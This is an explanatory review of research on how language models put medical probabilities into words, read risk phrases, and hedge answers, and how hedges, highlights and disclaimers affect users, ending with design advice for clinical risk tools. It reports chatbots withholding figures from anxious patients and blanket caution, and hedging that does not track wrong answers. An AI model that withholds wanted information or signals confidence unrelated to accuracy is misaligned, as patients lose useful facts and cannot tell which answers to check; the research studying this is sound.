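Because language models give unreliable probabilities, one option is to have a validated calculator produce the number and the model explain it. The model must then put a figure such as 4% into words. In a 2026 test, the best model was very good at choosing a phrase for how likely an event is, but much worse at describing how uncertain the estimate is. Most of the small models were bad at both.

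### Choosing a phrase for a known number

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested nine models with invented predictions, so they knew the right answers in advance. Each prediction combined one of ten likelihoods, from 5% to 95%, with one of ten sample sizes, from 50 to 950, making 100 combinations. Larger samples meant less uncertainty. For each combination, the researchers generated 100 numbers scattered around the likelihood, similar to the output of prediction software that runs the same case many times and gets a slightly different probability each time.

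Each prompt gave the model the 100 numbers (0.08, 0.06, 0.12 and so on) and a short description of what they predicted, such as a flood, cancer, a severe allergic reaction to a drug or a sighting of the northern lights. The model had to pick one of seven likelihood phrases, ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven uncertainty phrases, ranging from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The researchers ran every prompt ten times.

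The consistency score is the share of matching pairs among the ten answers to the same prompt. If a model answers "unlikely" nine times and "very unlikely" once, 36 of the 45 possible pairs match, so the score is 0.8.

The other score measures whether stronger phrases go with higher numbers. It compares every two predictions to which the model gave different phrases. A pair earns one point if the stronger phrase went with the higher number, half a point if the numbers were equal, and nothing if the order was wrong. The score is then

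(points earned / points possible) × (log of the number of phrases used / log 7).

The second part penalises a model for leaving phrases unused. A model that used only three of the seven phrases would score 0.56 even if it ordered them perfectly.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues call this a calibration score, but it only measures whether a model uses stronger phrases for higher probabilities. A model that called a 60% chance "unlikely" could still get a perfect score if it used stronger phrases for everything above 60%. The table therefore calls the score "ordering". The number after some models' names is their size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model.

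| Model | Likelihood: ordering | Likelihood: consistency | Uncertainty: ordering | Uncertainty: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
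| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

GPT-5.4 was by far the best at choosing likelihood phrases that matched the numbers. It always gave the same phrase for the same prompt, and its phrases became steadily stronger as the numbers rose. They also roughly fitted their meanings on published expert scales, including the UN climate panel's. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average, while most of the other models were off by 24 to 41. Consistency alone is weak evidence of quality, since DeepSeek-R1 7B nearly always repeated its likelihood phrase but had the worst ordering score.

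Even GPT-5.4's result reveals little about how it would describe small medical risks. The lowest likelihood in the test was 5%, and GPT-5.4 used all seven phrases, so it must have called something with at least a 5% chance "exceptionally unlikely", a phrase the climate panel reserves for chances below 1%. The scoring encourages this mistake because it penalizes unused phrases. The score of 0.96 also can't show whether GPT-5.4 would use different words for risks of 0.5% and 4%, which fell on opposite sides of the decision threshold in the earlier worked example.

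A shorter list of phrases didn't help. When the researchers cut each list to five, GPT-5.4's likelihood score fell to 0.79.

GPT-4, an older model, did less well on a similar task. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, gave it small samples of data and asked it to complete a sentence about the next measurement. In one question, 12 of 20 specimens were less than 99 units tall, and GPT-4 had to choose whether the next one was "almost certainly", "likely to be", "maybe", "unlikely to be" or "almost certainly not" below 99. It did better than guessing, but its answers were often inconsistent. Having it reason step by step before answering led to a clear improvement on only one of the four measures of consistency.

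### Why the uncertainty scores are so low

GPT-5.4 had the best uncertainty score of the nine models, at only 0.37. All nine relied on a few moderate phrases, such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", regardless of the sample size. A patient whose 4% risk was estimated from 100 earlier cases could easily get the same phrase as one whose 4% risk was estimated from 10,000.

Part of the poor result comes from how the researchers measured uncertainty. The main score treats two predictions as equally uncertain if they have the same sample size, even when their numbers spread differently. With a sample size of 250, nearly all the numbers fall within about 3 percentage points of the likelihood if it is 5%, but within about 6 points if it is 45%. A model could reasonably call the first prediction more certain. Variance, which measures how widely the numbers spread, is a fairer test of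 a model that is given only the numbers. When the researchers used it instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 and Qwen3 32B's to 0.54.

Models that avoided the phrase "completely uncertain" also lost marks under the penalty for unused phrases. Yet the phrase would have been a strange description of any of the predictions, because even the least certain ones spread only about 14 points either way. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may disadvantage models that deliberately avoid extreme language.

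The models might also have had trouble working out the likelihood and sample size from 100 raw numbers, so the researchers tested this by stating both figures in the prompt. No model improved, and GPT-5.4 performed exactly as before. The researchers conclude that the models' difficulty is in choosing the words.

This makes sense for the uncertainty phrases, because there is no familiar scale for whether a sample size of 350 counts as "somewhat certain" or "highly certain". Likelihood phrases do have published scales, which were probably in the models' training data. That could explain why GPT-5.4 did so much better on likelihood, although the study didn't test this.

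### What models take the words to mean

A chatbot also has to interpret these words when a patient pastes in a leaflet or a doctor's letter. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn 11 words and phrases into numbers from 0 to 100 and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models' averages put the words in the same order as people's and nearly matched them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

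For the other words, the models tended to give higher numbers than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at about 37. Some people take "possible" to mean almost no chance, and others take it to mean about an even chance. People's numbers for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to 85, while the models' add up to about 96.

Petridis and colleagues warn that this gap could falsely reassure patients. If a model uses "unlikely" for a 23% chance of side effects, a reader who takes the word to mean 18% will underestimate the risk. The warning depends on models using a word in the same sense when writing as when reading.

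Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker found a different pattern in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (JAMA Network Open, December 2025). They asked four commercial models, in the style of patients, what a word meant for a medical condition, and instructed the models to answer with a single number. The table shows the models' average answers for mild conditions and calm questions, next to laypeople's average readings from the earlier review.

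| Word | Laypeople | ChatGPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Grok 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10.0% | 4.9% | 6.0% | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| Unlikely | 17.7% | 18.0% | 20.0% | 18.5% | 20.5% |
| Possible | 43.3% | 24.7% | 55.5% | 13.8% | 26.2% |
| Common | 58.7% | 38.5% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 16.5% |
| Likely | 71.9% | 67.5% | 74.2% | 66.8% | 67.8% |

The models largely agreed with laypeople, and with each other, on what "unlikely" and "likely" mean. They disagreed widely on "common", so two people who asked different chatbots about the same leaflet could get very different ideas of the risk.

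Jackson and colleagues conclude that the models' estimates were closer to laypeople's than to the official European definitions. That is true of Gemini's estimate for "common", but Claude's, at 16.5%, is much nearer to the official maximum of 10% than to laypeople's 58.7%. For "rare", even the lowest estimate, Grok's 1.6%, was 16 times the official maximum of 0.1%.

In Jackson and colleagues' study, three of the four models gave "possible" a lower probability than laypeople do, the opposite of what Petridis and colleagues found on average. The two studies used different models and different human averages, and only Jackson and colleagues mentioned a medical condition. Lowering every model's probabilities by a few points wouldn't fix the problem, because some models already give these words probabilities that are too low.

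The models also interpreted the same word differently depending on the question. For 33 of the 40 pairings of four models and ten words, the average number the model assigned to the word shifted significantly when the condition was serious or the patient sounded anxious. People also interpret these words a little differently for severe outcomes, but a patient's anxiety should not change what "rare" means in a leaflet.

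Tang and colleagues found that GPT-4 also interpreted 12 of 17 phrases differently from people. Ballon's *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough* reports that the published version of their study found a mismatch between people and AI systems for 13 of the 17. That version also found that GPT-4 often read "likely" as about four-fifths, where a person might take it to mean two-thirds.

### From number to word and back

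Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model used words consistently. They picked a random number from 0 to 100 and asked the model for a word that described it. In a separate query, they asked the model what number that word meant. If 30 became "unlikely" and "unlikely" became 20, the error was 10 points. They repeated this test 150 times for each model.

GPT-5.5 had an average error of 4.5 points, GPT-5.4 of 5.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 of 6.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 of 6.6, compared with about 25 for a model that always returned 50. Some error is unavoidable because models have a limited vocabulary. GPT-5.4 returned only nine different numbers, and the smallest possible average error with nine evenly spaced numbers is 2.8 points.

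Four small models (Qwen 14B, GPT-5.4 nano, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B) had average errors of 26 to 28 points, worse than a model that always answered 50. Mistral's results were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Size also seems to matter within a model family, since Gemma 4 26B had an average error of 7.6 points and the 8B version had an average error of 20.7.

Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent, but it sometimes caused errors in the small ones. GPT-5.4 nano once reversed the scale and gave "impossible" a 90% chance. The open model gpt-oss-20b rated "almost certain" at 1% because it had estimated how often the exact text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing.

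The gap between large and small models matters to a hospital that runs a small model on its own computers to keep records private. It can also matter to people using a well-known chatbot, who may not know which version is answering them. GPT-5.4 nano's average error was five times as large as GPT-5.4's.

People may misunderstand a model's word for a number even if the model can convert the word back to nearly the same number. A model could use "possible" for 51% and convert it back to 51% every time, while a patient takes it to mean 10%. An average error of 5 percentage points would also be large for many medical risks, because it could turn 4% into 9%. The test drew its numbers from the whole scale, so it included few risks that small.

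### When a chatbot doesn't give a number

In another experiment, Jackson and colleagues asked their patient-style questions without telling the models to give a number. Each model answered 800 prompts. ChatGPT-4o gave no number in 93.5% of its answers, Gemini 2.0 in 93.0%, Grok 2.0 in 76.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 30.9%.

Most of the models were even less likely to give a number when the condition was serious or the question sounded anxious. For anxious questions, the share of answers without a number rose to 91.0% for Grok and 42.8% for Claude. Anxious wording also made the answers 69% longer but slightly easier to read.

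A chatbot that sees only the word "rare" can have a good reason to leave out a number, because the word alone doesn't show what frequency the writer meant. But it could explain this and give the official range, which would help a worried patient more than a longer answer without any figure. Most patients don't want words alone, so these models left out information that people value, and did so most often when answering those with the most reason to ask.

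The models in that experiment date from early 2025 or before, but newer ones also change their style to suit the patient's fears. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro on unruptured brain aneurysms (weak, bulging arteries). Some of the imaginary patients feared a rupture and others feared the treatment.

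GPT-5.4 used 1.35 hedging words per 100 words when the patient feared treatment and 1.03 when the patient feared a rupture. Its answers averaged about 98 words, so the difference is roughly one hedging word in every three answers. Gemini's answers differed more, with the recommendation at the very start of 30% of those to patients who feared treatment but only 4.5% of those to patients who feared a rupture. These differences in style don't show that either model described the risk itself differently.

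### The model's own beliefs and the language of the question

If a doctor's letter calls a diagnosis "probable", a model summarising the letter should convey the same probability, even if it would have estimated a different one. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested whether models can separate a speaker's view from their own. They gave ten models sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how likely Sonia thought rain was. When the models could not know whether the statement was true, seven of the ten matched the typical human reading better than an individual person usually did.

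The researchers then used general-knowledge statements, half of them true and half false. A speaker's "likely" should mean the same whether the statement is true or false, but the six best models gave readings 7 points lower on average when it was false. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference. In a further test with 400 statements, nine of the ten models had gaps of about 6 to 17 points.

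Belem and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two short passages. For one saying that human activity was the "probable" main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" this. For the other, which described a link between early vaccination and autism as "probable", it wrote that the study "suggests" a "possible link". The weaker headline may be better for the public, since vaccines don't cause autism, but it understates the passage's conclusion. The same tendency could distort a letter from a doctor who has good reason to think that a patient's risk is unusual. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may be better.

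The language of the question can also affect how models interpret these words. Tang and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in English and Chinese. Most differences were minor, but the typical reading of "highly likely" shifted by 10 points in both models, and the reading of "we doubt" shifted by 65 points in GPT-3.5 and 40 in GPT-4. Translation may explain much of the shift for "we doubt", because the usual Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect". ERNIE-4, a model trained mostly on Chinese text, was also 40 points away from the human reading of that phrase. A developer who has checked a tool's wording in English therefore can't assume it will work in other languages.

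### Words about the model's own answers

"Very likely" can describe the chance of a heart attack or express confidence in an answer, as in "the answer is very likely B". In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the second use. They had models answer test questions and express their confidence in words. For each phrase, they calculated the value that best predicted whether the answer was right and compared it with an average of human ratings.

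In GPT-4o's answers to science questions, "very likely" had a value of 0.355, while people rated the phrase at 0.853. "Almost certain" had a value of 0.677 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for people. The values for "sure" were close, at 0.839 for GPT-4o and 0.83 for people.

These values run from exactly 0 for "likely" to exactly 1 for "absolutely certain", which suggests a relative scale, so they probably don't show how often GPT-4o was right. But they indicate that its answers were less reliable when it wrote "very likely" than when it wrote "sure", although people rate the two phrases about equally. Duan and colleagues found that values calculated for one model also worked moderately well for others, so models seem to share some of these habits. GPT-4o is an old model, and a patient's risk, unlike a test question, has no known correct answer to check against.

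### Tests of high and low labels

To choose the right risk label, a model needs the cut points that apply. The simplest test would be to give it a probability and the cut points, and ask for the label. The closest studies instead give the model facts about a patient, so a wrong label may come from a wrong estimate of the probability.

In *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain*, Heston and Lewis (2024) gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT-4 the five HEART items for 10,000 invented patients. Its scores put 2,405 of them at low risk, but 581 of those (24%) were at moderate or high risk by the real HEART score. It also weighted the items differently in each new conversation. The researchers converted its scores to the HEART scale themselves, so the study tests ChatGPT's scoring more than its choice of words.

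In the more recent *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, Santos, Duarte and colleagues (2026) traced where the errors arise. They gave 11 models 30 invented patient notes in Portuguese and English and asked them to choose one of three European categories for cardiovascular risk: low-to-moderate, high or very high. The cut points depend on age, so a ten-year risk of 3% is "high" for a 45-year-old but "low-to-moderate" for a 55-year-old. The prompt contained neither the cut points nor the risk formula, so the models had to recall both.

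Ten of the 11 models underestimated risk more often than they overestimated it. GPT-4o came closest to the labels chosen by a panel of cardiologists, with an agreement of 0.69, where 1 is perfect. Individual doctors scored 0.52, though with only 30 cases the difference could be due to chance.

The models extracted the main risk factors from the notes almost perfectly. For the 20 patients the formula applied to, Santos and colleagues entered the facts each model had extracted into a spreadsheet that calculated the risk and assigned the label. Agreement with the cardiologists was then between 0.85 and 0.90 for every model. So most of the errors came from the calculation or the cut points, and ordinary software can handle both.

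In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied how models separate high from low risk when they are given no cutoff. They gave four open models from 2024 the records of 768 women and asked them to label each woman's risk of diabetes "HIGH" or "LOW". All four leaned towards "HIGH", but to different degrees. Llama 3.1 8B gave that label to 51% of the women who did not develop diabetes, and Qwen 2.5 7B gave it to 72%. A hospital that switched from one model to the other would unintentionally change what "high risk" means.

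The researchers then told the models how much worse one kind of error was than the other. A larger penalty for missed cases lowers the decision threshold, so it should make a model choose "HIGH" more often, while a larger penalty for false alarms should make it choose "LOW" more often.

Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed this test. They involved the larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, and both models failed when the researchers rephrased the instruction. In many of the failures, a bigger number shifted the model's answers in the same direction regardless of which error the number referred to. Yet the models' internal activity contained enough information to rank the women by risk about as well as conventional prediction models do.

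Newer models may be better at adjusting their threshold for calling a case an emergency. In the triage study described earlier, GPT-5-mini caught more emergencies once the researchers told it how much worse it was to miss one than to raise a false alarm. But that test only increased the penalty for missed emergencies, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5-mini would raise its threshold when false alarms are the worse error.

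## Do hedged answers make users more careful?

Hedges can make people more careful. In the best experiment on medical questions, people accepted fewer wrong answers when some answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Hedging every answer is much less useful, because it doesn't show people which answers to check.

### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 American adults eight yes-or-no medical questions that a quick web search would not settle. Participants could use any source they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. The researchers adapted these answers from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to report only favourable results.

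The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group saw no AI answers, and another saw AI answers without hedges. In the other two groups, half of the AI answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The hedges were placed at random, so right and wrong answers were equally likely to have one.

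| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 3.95 | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 3.66 | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 3.80 | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | Not asked | 74.2% |

First-person hedges reduced agreement and confidence and raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. Impersonal hedges had roughly half as much effect on all three, and those differences could be due to chance. But people who saw impersonal hedges agreed less often with the hedged answers (70.9%) than with the answers that had no hedge (84.7%).

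The two kinds of hedge may suggest different reasons for doubt. When the researchers asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group mentioned the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. People in the impersonal group more often thought the question was hard or the sources conflicted. Someone who reads "it's not clear" may conclude that nobody knows the answer and see little point in looking elsewhere.

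The people without AI did best, partly because they looked things up. They reported searching the web for 93% of questions, compared with 19% in the group that saw unhedged answers. On questions the AI got wrong, the unhedged group answered 33% correctly, compared with 65% for people without AI. The AI in the experiment was wrong half the time, which is much worse than current chatbots, so the experiment probably overstates both the harm from AI answers and the benefit of hedging them.

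### Showing which part of an answer is uncertain

A hedge at the start of an answer doesn't show which part of the answer is doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested more detailed displays with 192 American graduates who did not work in medicine. The participants answered eight medical questions using answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw the plain answers, and a second also saw an uncertainty percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The last group saw uncertain words highlighted in red.

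None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 65.7% with plain answers, 64.8% with highlighted words, 64.6% with the diagram and 61.7% with a single percentage. These differences could be due to chance. Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often (73.0%, against 67.4% with plain answers).

The diagram made people check less. Those who saw it opened a link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the plain group, and ran a web search for 25%, compared with 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers, so overconfidence doesn't explain why they checked less. The researchers suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability for themselves. People may also have taken it as a sign that someone had already checked the answer.

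Poor uncertainty estimates could explain why none of the displays helped. The percentages were based on the model's own statements, which are often overconfident, and the researchers deliberately did not select the good ones. The red words showed where the model was unsure which word to write next. That may have little to do with whether a medical claim is true, so a wrong answer with few red words may have looked safe.

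### Why people believe wrong answers

People find it hard to tell from a model's text whether an answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answers to exam or trivia questions were correct. On the exam questions, people generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. Given one right answer and one wrong one, they rated the right one higher only about 60% of the time, little better than guessing. The models' next-word probabilities ranked the right answer higher 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about the models' errors that readers could not get from the text.

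Longer explanations made this worse. The researchers had the models write explanations of different lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations were typically 115 words and its short ones 34. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". This could be a particular problem for worried patients, because the chatbots in an experiment described earlier gave much longer answers to anxious questions.

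Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, found a similar problem with medical advice. They showed about 100 people answers from doctors on a health website and from GPT-3, an early language model, without saying who wrote them. On a five-point scale, people gave an average trust rating of 4.06 to GPT-3 answers that physicians had judged inaccurate, and 3.85 to the doctors' answers. Participants said they were about as likely to follow the inaccurate answers as the doctors' answers.

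The participants imagined themselves as the patient, and they found the doctors' answers harder to understand, which may have lowered their trust. Still, few of them seem to have noticed that the inaccurate answers were bad, and the Oxford volunteers had the same problem.

### A hedge on every answer or only on doubtful ones

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 medical questions and gets 10 wrong. The user has time to check 20 answers, and checking a wrong answer always reveals the error. The table shows how many errors the user will find, depending on which answers are hedged.

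| Answers with a hedge | Wrong answers among them | Errors found in 20 checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2 on average |
| All 100 | 10 (10%) | 2 on average |
| 20 chosen at random | 2 on average (10%) | 2 on average |
| The 20 most doubtful | 8 (40%) | 8 |

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and the user has time to check 20. If every answer has a hedge, the user has to choose which ones to check at random, as if there were no hedges, and will find about two errors. If only the 20 doubtful answers have a hedge, and eight of the errors are among them, the user can check those 20 and find all eight. The user can also be more confident in the 80 unhedged answers, because only two of them are wrong.

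By Bayes' theorem, a hedge multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by

(share of wrong answers with a hedge) / (share of right answers with a hedge).

When only the doubtful answers have a hedge, 8 of the 10 wrong answers and 12 of the 90 right ones are hedged. Hedges are then 6 times as common on wrong answers as on right ones, so a hedge raises the odds of an error from 1:9 to 6:9, and the probability from 10% to 40%. When every answer has a hedge, this factor is 1 and the probability stays at 10%. If hedges were more common on right answers than on wrong ones, the factor would be below 1 and users would check the answers that are less likely to be wrong.

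The random hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment also had a factor of 1, yet they raised accuracy because half of the AI's answers were wrong, which gave people a lot to gain from doubting it. When the AI was wrong, a hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% in the first-person group and from 32.8% to 48.0% in the impersonal group. When the AI was right, a hedge lowered accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% in the first-person group and from 94.8% to 83.1% in the impersonal group.

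If the effects were the same for a system that is wrong only 10% of the time, a random hedge would lower accuracy by about 2 points in the first person (0.1 × 8.4 − 0.9 × 3.0) and by about 9 points in the impersonal form (0.1 × 15.2 − 0.9 × 11.7). This calculation is rough because the estimates are imprecise and people might react differently to a system that is usually right. But it suggests that hedging only the doubtful answers becomes more important as models improve.

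Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of selective hedging from the cases in their data where the hedge happened to match the model's next-word probability. For example, an answer with a low probability might come with "I am not sure." In these cases, people were significantly better at judging which answers were right.

However, their own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. Most of them didn't know the subject. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Recognising a doubtful answer only helps people who can find a better one, for example by searching the web or asking a doctor.

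Language models don't yet reliably hedge when they are wrong, just as their words for risk don't reliably match the probability. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) examined five commercial models and found that some used confident phrases when they were right and doubtful ones when they were wrong, while others did the opposite. It also describes a test by journalists in which ChatGPT gave wrong answers about the sources of news articles 67% of the time but hedged only 7.5% of its answers. Even if all those hedges were on wrong answers, almost nine in ten wrong answers had none.

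### Medical disclaimers

A medical disclaimer is a statement that the chatbot is not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common patient questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, so the size of the fall depends partly on which models they tested. They used the developers' interface, which doesn't show the general notices that appear in chat apps, such as "AI can make mistakes".

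Across all the years, the disclaimers appeared in 12.6% of answers about mental health, but in only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of those about drug safety and interactions, two topics where errors are most dangerous.

Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, and newer models often give that advice. For *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), Flathers, Noorily and colleagues collected 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about mental health cases. Only 11% contained a disclaimer, but 85% recommended seeing a professional. The 85% figure may be too high, because a language model did the counting and human coders found this advice less often in a sample. Qwen 3.5 Plus included a disclaimer in 91% of its answers, while 21 of the 41 models did so in fewer than 2%.

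When the question came from a patient or a relative, 95% of the answers recommended seeing a professional. This was often good advice, because most of the cases described conditions that might need treatment. But a recommendation that appears in nearly every answer can't help people tell which problems are serious.

There is little evidence that readers heed disclaimers. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to rate 15 chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. The share who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for answers with a disclaimer, and from 41% to about 88% for those without one. The answers also differed in other ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of the disclaimer.

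Tentative wording made little difference either. For accurate answers, people's average rating of how confident the chatbot sounded was 5.3 out of 7 when the wording was tentative and 5.4 when it was confident. Inaccurate answers averaged about 4 with either wording, so people may have been rating how convincing the advice was. Some of the hedges were also very weak. In one inaccurate answer, the chatbot told a person with a headache and disturbed vision that it was "probably just eye strain or dehydration". Kim and colleagues' hedges were much more explicit and came at the start of the answer.

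A longer warning can lower trust in a chatbot without making people more certain about when to rely on it. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 American adults to see either the short notice quoted in the title or a series of cards about the risks of language models, with examples of bad health advice. Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the notice and 2.73 with the cards, and it fell further when the cards described risks specific to health.

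But people who read the cards were no more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot for health questions. Every group saw some kind of warning, so the experiment can't show whether the short notice has any effect. The experiment also measured attitudes, and lower trust is an improvement only if people still use good advice.

### The cost of too much caution

Warnings can make people reject good advice as well as bad. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three ways to make people more careful with advice from GPT-4o: a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and hints in place of a direct answer. The 400 participants solved logic problems from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. All three methods reduced reliance on bad advice, but generally on good advice too. Only the disclaimer made people better at judging when to rely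 on the model, and only on the logic problems.

*Interacting with fallible AI* describes four experiments in which researchers told some participants to stay sceptical and check every piece of advice from an AI system. The instruction helped in only one experiment, and overall it, if anything, slightly worsened performance.

Like ChatGPT Health's overly urgent advice, blanket caution in medicine can also lead to unnecessary appointments. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a sore throat, and 20 of them need a doctor. If the chatbot tells everyone to see a doctor and they all go, 980 of the visits are unnecessary. If people have seen the same advice so often that only one in ten follows it, 98 visits are still unnecessary, and 18 of the 20 people who need a doctor stay at home.

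None of these experiments lasted long enough to test whether people stop noticing a repeated warning. But some of Kim and colleagues' participants already had reasons to dismiss the hedges. One thought the AI expressed uncertainty "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong". People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system in future, which could leave them worse off if it gives better advice than their other sources.

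### Evidence from clinicians

All of these experiments with hedges and warnings tested the general public. The closest evidence on clinicians comes from a small additional study by Shekar and colleagues, which tested whether physicians judge an answer differently when they know it came from AI. Three physicians who knew the source rated GPT-3's answers less accurate and less complete than the doctors' answers, while six others who did not know the source rated the two about equally. Because the groups contained different physicians, some of the gap could reflect how strictly each person rated.

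Rating all AI-written answers lower doesn't help a physician find the wrong ones. In the Kenyan study, clinicians sometimes followed harmful advice even though they knew it came from an AI. Hedging only some answers might help clinicians more than patients, because a clinician who doubts an answer can examine the patient or order a test. Nobody seems to have tested this in a trial.

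## How should a clinical tool built on a language model report risk?

A clinical tool can use a language model to read notes and explain results, but it should take the probability from a validated calculator. It should report that probability with the time span it covers and include what the reader should do next. Most parts of this design have some supporting evidence, but there seems to be no trial of the whole design.

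### From the notes to the message

Suppose a hospital wants such a tool for chest pain. As in the fixed-rule system for the HEART score, the language model extracts the facts from the notes, and the tool prompts for any missing fact that could change what the patient should do.

Ordinary software then calculates the risk, using a formula that researchers have checked on similar patients. A formula that is accurate in one country may be inaccurate in another. For example, the Swedish suicide risk calculator OxSATS overestimated the risk in Oxford. A hospital therefore needs to compare the formula's predictions with its own records and correct the formula if necessary.

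A tool that gives a patient's risk as a number should also give the time frame. *Development and Usability of ADappt* (Van Maurik, Visser and colleagues, 2019) describes a Dutch web tool, built without a language model, that estimates the chance that someone with mild cognitive impairment will develop dementia from Alzheimer's disease. For a hypothetical 67-year-old woman, the tool gives 13% within one year and 47% within three, so either figure could mislead her without the time frame. Yet only 68 of the 198 leaflets and websites examined in *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* gave one.

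Readers also need to know whom the number describes. Bonner, Trevena and colleagues (2021), in *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, give the example of a patient who hears that the antidepressant fluoxetine carries a 30–50% chance of sexual problems. She might think she will have problems in 30% of her own sexual encounters, when the figure is the share of patients who have them. "About 4 in 100 people with test results like yours" makes this mistake less likely. Bonner and colleagues also recommend keeping the same denominator throughout, so a message that compares risks of 4% and 0.1% should give them as 40 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000.

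The tool should add a label only if the label has published cut points and an action for each category. The language model doesn't need to choose the label, because ordinary code can compare the calculated risk with the cut points.

The tool should state the uncertainty of its estimate in a separate sentence, with a level of detail that suits the reader. The clinicians who advised van Maurik and colleagues wanted confidence intervals, which show how far off an estimate might plausibly be, and a way to look up how the formula performs. Bonner and colleagues are more cautious about giving such ranges to patients, because people often find them unpleasant and hard to understand, and may avoid a treatment just because its numbers are less certain.

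Finally, the message needs to include an instruction on what to do, with the signs that mean the person should get urgent help. The anaesthetists in Utrecht found a percentage hard to use without an instruction.

### The "low risk" message, rewritten

Take the person with a 4% chance of a heart attack within 30 days, whom a language model called "low risk". Suppose they are now in an emergency department, and their electrocardiogram and first troponin test are normal. The hospital's calculator bases the 4% on 1,000 similar patients, 40 of whom had a heart attack. Its protocol calls for more testing above 2%, the threshold that Kline and colleagues calculated. These details are invented, and a real hospital would need its own doctors to write the instructions. The patient's message could read:

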